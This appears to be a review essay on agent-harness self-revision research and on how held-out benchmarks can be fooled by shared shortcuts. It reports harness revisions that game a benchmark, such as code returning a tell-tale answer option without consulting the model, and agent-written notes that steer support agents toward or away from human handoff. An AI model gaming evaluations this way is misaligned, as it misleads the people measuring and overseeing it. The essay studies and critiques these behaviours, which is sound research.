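A held-out test can still mislead if its tasks share a flaw with the training tasks. Many LiveMath questions include an option stating that another option is correct but a stronger result can be proved. This option appeared in 21 of the 35 search questions and was the right answer every time. It was also the right answer to 53 of the 124 test questions.

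All three revision methods found the pattern. One produced code that checked for the phrase and returned that option without calling the model, another made the option the default choice in a skill, and the third put a rule in the prompt. With the first harness, the 0.8-billion-parameter model got all 53 test questions with the phrase right, and 22 of the other 71 (31%). Its overall score of 60% on unseen questions would look like a success to anyone who did not separate the two groups.

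*Bad Genius* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) calls this a benchmark-wide shortcut, meaning one that relies on how the benchmark presents all its tasks. A task-specific shortcut, by contrast, might be a rule that recognizes one question and opens the right document. To detect a benchmark-wide shortcut, an evaluator has to keep the tasks and change how they are presented.

Suppose R(H) is the score of harness H with the published presentation and R′(H) its score after the change. The loss of gain is

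Δ = [R(H₁) − R(H₀)] − [R′(H₁) − R′(H₀)]

The formula includes the original harness H₀ because a new presentation may make the tasks harder for every harness. The revised harness's loss counts against the revision only to the extent that it exceeds H₀'s loss.

Nobody can list every shortcut in advance, so Zhu and colleagues built CHASE, a system that searches for them. After each revision of the harness, a second agent, the Challenger, looks for a change in how the tasks are presented that removes as much of the gain as possible. Programs check that the tasks, answers and scoring stay the same. If the loss also appears on tasks the Challenger did not use in its search, CHASE stores the change, and later versions of the harness must keep their gain under it. A final set of tasks is held back until the harness is finished.

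One of their benchmarks, OfficeQA, asks questions about US Treasury bulletins, where a statement of units ("in thousands of dollars") nearly always comes just before a table. CHASE's first revised harness told the agent to keep track of the unit of every number. On 49 questions, this harness scored 8.2 points higher than the original. When the Challenger changed the format of the search results, it scored 5.1 points lower. Keeping track of units is good advice for reading any financial table, so the reversal probably means that the agent had come to depend on finding them in the usual place.

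### The same bug reports in another format

Zhu and colleagues also tested CHASE on difficult tasks from SWE-Bench Pro. Here the Challenger put tags around each bug report and reversed the order of the fields in the output of every command. The repository, the hidden tests and the wording of the report did not change. The comparison method, HarnessEvolve, revises harnesses with the help of reference solutions and held-out validation, but never changes the presentation. On 21 sealed tasks, with five attempts each, the results were:

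| Harness | Published format | Changed format | Gain over original, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 56.19% | 57.14% | |
| HarnessEvolve | 64.76% | 60.95% | 8.57, 3.81 points |
| CHASE | 67.62% | 67.62% | 11.43, 10.48 points |

HarnessEvolve lost more than half of its gain when the format changed, but the loss amounts to a few attempts. Out of 105, it had four fewer successes in the changed format, while the original harness had one more. The confidence intervals for the differences between HarnessEvolve's and CHASE's scores include zero. CHASE also had an advantage, because it had already revised its harness to cope with this change. Its result is evidence that the protection carries over to new tasks, but not that it would hold under a change CHASE had not encountered.

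The best evidence for benchmark-wide shortcuts comes from Syn-Ledger, a set of artificial bookkeeping tasks. Zhu and colleagues planted the shortcuts themselves, so they could remove them all. On 208 sealed tasks, removing the shortcuts lowered HarnessEvolve's score from 93.6% to 18.3% and CHASE's from 87.2% to 38.3%. But the original harness's score also fell, from 81.9% to 15.2%, so agents used the planted shortcuts even before anyone had revised the harness.

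Zhu and colleagues prove a bound on how much gain would disappear if every shortcut were removed. In the simplest case, one of the m presentations tested is already free of shortcuts. Then, with probability at least 1 − α/2,

true loss ≤ largest measured loss + √( 8·ln(4m/α) / n )

where n is the number of sealed tasks. For the SWE-Bench Pro experiment, with m = 2, n = 21 and α = 0.05, the square root is 1.39, or 139 percentage points. As with the bound for repeated test use, a guarantee of this size is empty, and getting the margin down to five points would take about 16,000 tasks. In practice, the evidence for CHASE is the measured scores.

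### Memory from 16 tasks, tested on 86 others

Held-out tests have also shown clear gains. *Recursive Experiential-Working Memory Evolution for Long-Horizon Agent Harnesses* (Yu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents Recuris, a memory system tested on the retail part of τ²-Bench. The agent acts as a customer service worker, talks to a simulated customer and changes orders in a database. An authoring agent read failed attempts at 16 of the 114 tasks, decided which part of the memory was at fault, and repaired it. Another 12 tasks were used to screen the repairs, and the remaining 86 were held out until the end.

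With the starting memory, the agent succeeded in 54.1% of its attempts at the 86 tasks. Yu and colleagues ran the procedure three times and tested nine versions of the memory. Eight raised the success rate by 9 to 17 points, with confidence intervals that excluded zero. The ninth raised it by 3.8 points, which is compatible with no effect, and according to the logs, the agent never used that version. Two runs with the starting memory had the same average success rate, although the confidence interval for the difference extended about seven points either way.

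The run continued past the 17-point version, and the next accepted changes reduced the gain to 9 points. Someone who could not see the test results would have had no obvious reason to stop at the best version, so a gain of about 10 points is a fairer expectation from a single run.

The memory seems to help the agent finish its work. Without it, the agent often agreed on a return or exchange with the customer and then ended the conversation without entering it. When a task required a database change, the agent made none in 42% of attempts without the memory, compared with 16% with Recuris. In a comparison on all 114 tasks, a checklist of unfinished requests raised success by 23.9 points on its own, while the written skills alone added 2.0 points, which could be chance. The checklist is unrelated to the answers to the 16 training tasks, so copying those answers is unlikely to explain most of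 the gain.

A habit that suits the whole benchmark is harder to rule out, because all 114 tasks use the same shop, tools, rules and type of simulated customer. Two separately built authoring agents wrote skills that discourage the agent from handing customers over to a human. That would raise the score on tasks the agent is supposed to solve itself, but a real shop might prefer more caution. Unlike Zhu and colleagues, Yu and colleagues did not change how the tasks were presented.

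Giving the same memory to other models raised success by 17.8 points for GPT-5.6 Sol and 15.6 for Claude Opus 5, so the lessons do not depend on the quirks of the model whose failures produced them. These figures cover all 114 tasks, including the 28 used to write and screen the memory, so the gain on new tasks alone may be smaller.

In two runs on airline tasks from the same benchmark, Yu and colleagues found no clear gain on the unseen tasks, which numbered 25 in one run and 29 in the other. The agent already succeeded in 73% and 81% of attempts at these. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, 13 runs of the procedure produced no repair that passed the screening. Yu and colleagues attribute this to the tasks' lack of a common structure, since a lesson from one rarely applies to the next.

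The screening may be part of the reason. Two runs of an unchanged memory can differ by more than 10 points on sets of 10 to 14 tasks, and in the retail experiments the screening rejected three versions that later turned out to help on the held-out tasks. It could have rejected useful repairs on Terminal-Bench too.

When Yu and colleagues instead adapted the memory to one Terminal-Bench task at a time, their results agreed with those of Wang and colleagues. With the same memory throughout, the agent solved 28 of 87 tasks on the first attempt and 51 within four attempts. With the memory rewritten between attempts, it solved 53, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

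### Agents that learn only from failures

Recuris learns from failures but checks each repair against real test results. *Self-Evolving Agents Can Repair Failures but Struggle to Generalize from Them* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, October 2026) tested agents without such results. The agents began with no notes, worked through tasks that the same model had failed three times before, and could learn only from new failures. They never saw a score, a correct answer or a successful attempt. The experiments covered ten models, three methods (which write memories, skills or harness guidance) and four environments, including ALFWorld and a corrected version of τ²-Bench.

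The agents often succeeded when they retried a failed task with their new notes. But they seldom improved for long on held-out tasks, and some got worse as the notes accumulated. Extending the ALFWorld run to 800 tasks did not help.

Part of the problem was that the agents misunderstood their failures. Zhao and colleagues read the notes and found, for example, that Qwen3.5-27B blamed the wrong cause in 53% of its memory updates on τ²-Bench. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 39% of its updates to harness guidance for the same benchmark. One agent told future agents to stop troubleshooting and transfer the customer after three failed explanations, even when repairs were still available.

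Better diagnosis was not enough to make notes reliably useful on new tasks. Zhao and colleagues removed every note they could not verify as correct and tested the rest in five combinations of model, method and environment. The agents solved more of the tasks the notes came from, but in four of the five combinations they did no better on held-out tasks than without notes. Many correct notes were too closely tied to the steps of one task. The rule about blank fields that SkillEvolver learned from a medical form had the same weakness, but here it appeared even in notes that people had approved.

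Qwen3.5-27B improved more on held-out tasks when it learned from successful attempts than from failed ones, even when it also received official feedback on the failures. Zhao and colleagues suggest that a successful attempt shows a complete working procedure, while a failed one shows only what to avoid. But the successes came from tasks the model had solved three times out of three, and the failures from tasks it had never solved, so task difficulty may explain part of the difference.

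### Following a harness as it changes

*SEAGym*, published in June 2026, provides a more complete set of measurements. Zheng, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *SEAGym*, save the harness at intervals during the revision and test the saved versions on separate sets of tasks. Validation tasks show whether a version has improved, and two final tests measure performance on new tasks of the same kind and of a different kind. A replay test repeats earlier tasks to measure forgetting:

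forgetting = max(0, original harness's score − final harness's score)

Without the replay test, a revision that improves some tasks and breaks others could look harmless.

Zheng and colleagues used 80 training tasks from Terminal-Bench 2.0 and the mathematics and physics questions of Humanity's Last Exam. They used the exam's computer science and engineering questions to test performance on a different kind of task. DeepSeek-V4-Flash attempted the tasks with three revision methods. Only AHE improved on the validation tasks as well as both final tests. ACE, which writes a playbook of advice, made modest gains on the final tests. Some useful versions also got worse with further revision, as the memory in Recuris did.

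The exam questions in the two final tests are probably more alike than their subjects suggest. They come from one benchmark and use the same style of question and answer, so a habit that suits the exam could help on both.

### Why the results differ

AHE did not help on new tasks in the study by Wang and colleagues, but it did in the one by Zheng and colleagues. Different agents used the artifacts in the two studies, and one study took all its tasks from Terminal-Bench while the other took only some. Wang and colleagues had 45 training tasks and a budget of five rounds, while Zheng and colleagues made five passes through 80 tasks in batches of 20. Any of these differences could have contributed to the conflicting results, and so could chance, since Wang and colleagues had only 34 test tasks.

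The kind of task is the best-supported explanation, because Yu and colleagues used the same procedure, authoring agent and model throughout. They got a clear gain on the retail tasks, no clear gain on the airline tasks and no accepted repair on Terminal-Bench. The retail tasks share their tools and rules, and the agent kept making the same correctable mistake. SkillEvolver produced gains on close variants of its training tasks, and earlier winning solutions produced gains in MLE-InsightBench. Both results fit this explanation, because the artifact's author could study closely related work.

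The gain from a memory also depends on how much the agent using it still has to learn, but not on that alone. Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash both succeeded in about 73% of their retail attempts without Recuris. The same memory added 15.6 points for Claude and 4.8 for Gemini, and the smaller gain could be due to chance. A memory can only correct mistakes that the model makes, and two models with the same score may fail for different reasons.

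Results on ALFWorld suggest that an artifact's author matters too. Ding and colleagues got nearly perfect scores on new games when Claude Opus 4.8 wrote the artifact, while the agents studied by Zhao and colleagues gained little in the same environment. Opus 4.8 could write a complete program, saw the scores of every earlier version and may have already known the benchmark, whereas Zhao's agents learned only from failures and saw no scores. The larger gain is therefore less trustworthy as evidence of learning, even though both results come from held-out games.

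No study has varied these factors one at a time. A direct test would have the same author write every artifact and the same agent use them, with equal numbers of training tasks from τ²-Bench retail and Terminal-Bench. It would score each artifact, and the original harness given the same compute, on at least a few hundred new tasks in both the published format and a changed one. Retail has only 114 tasks and Terminal-Bench 89, so someone would first have to write more.
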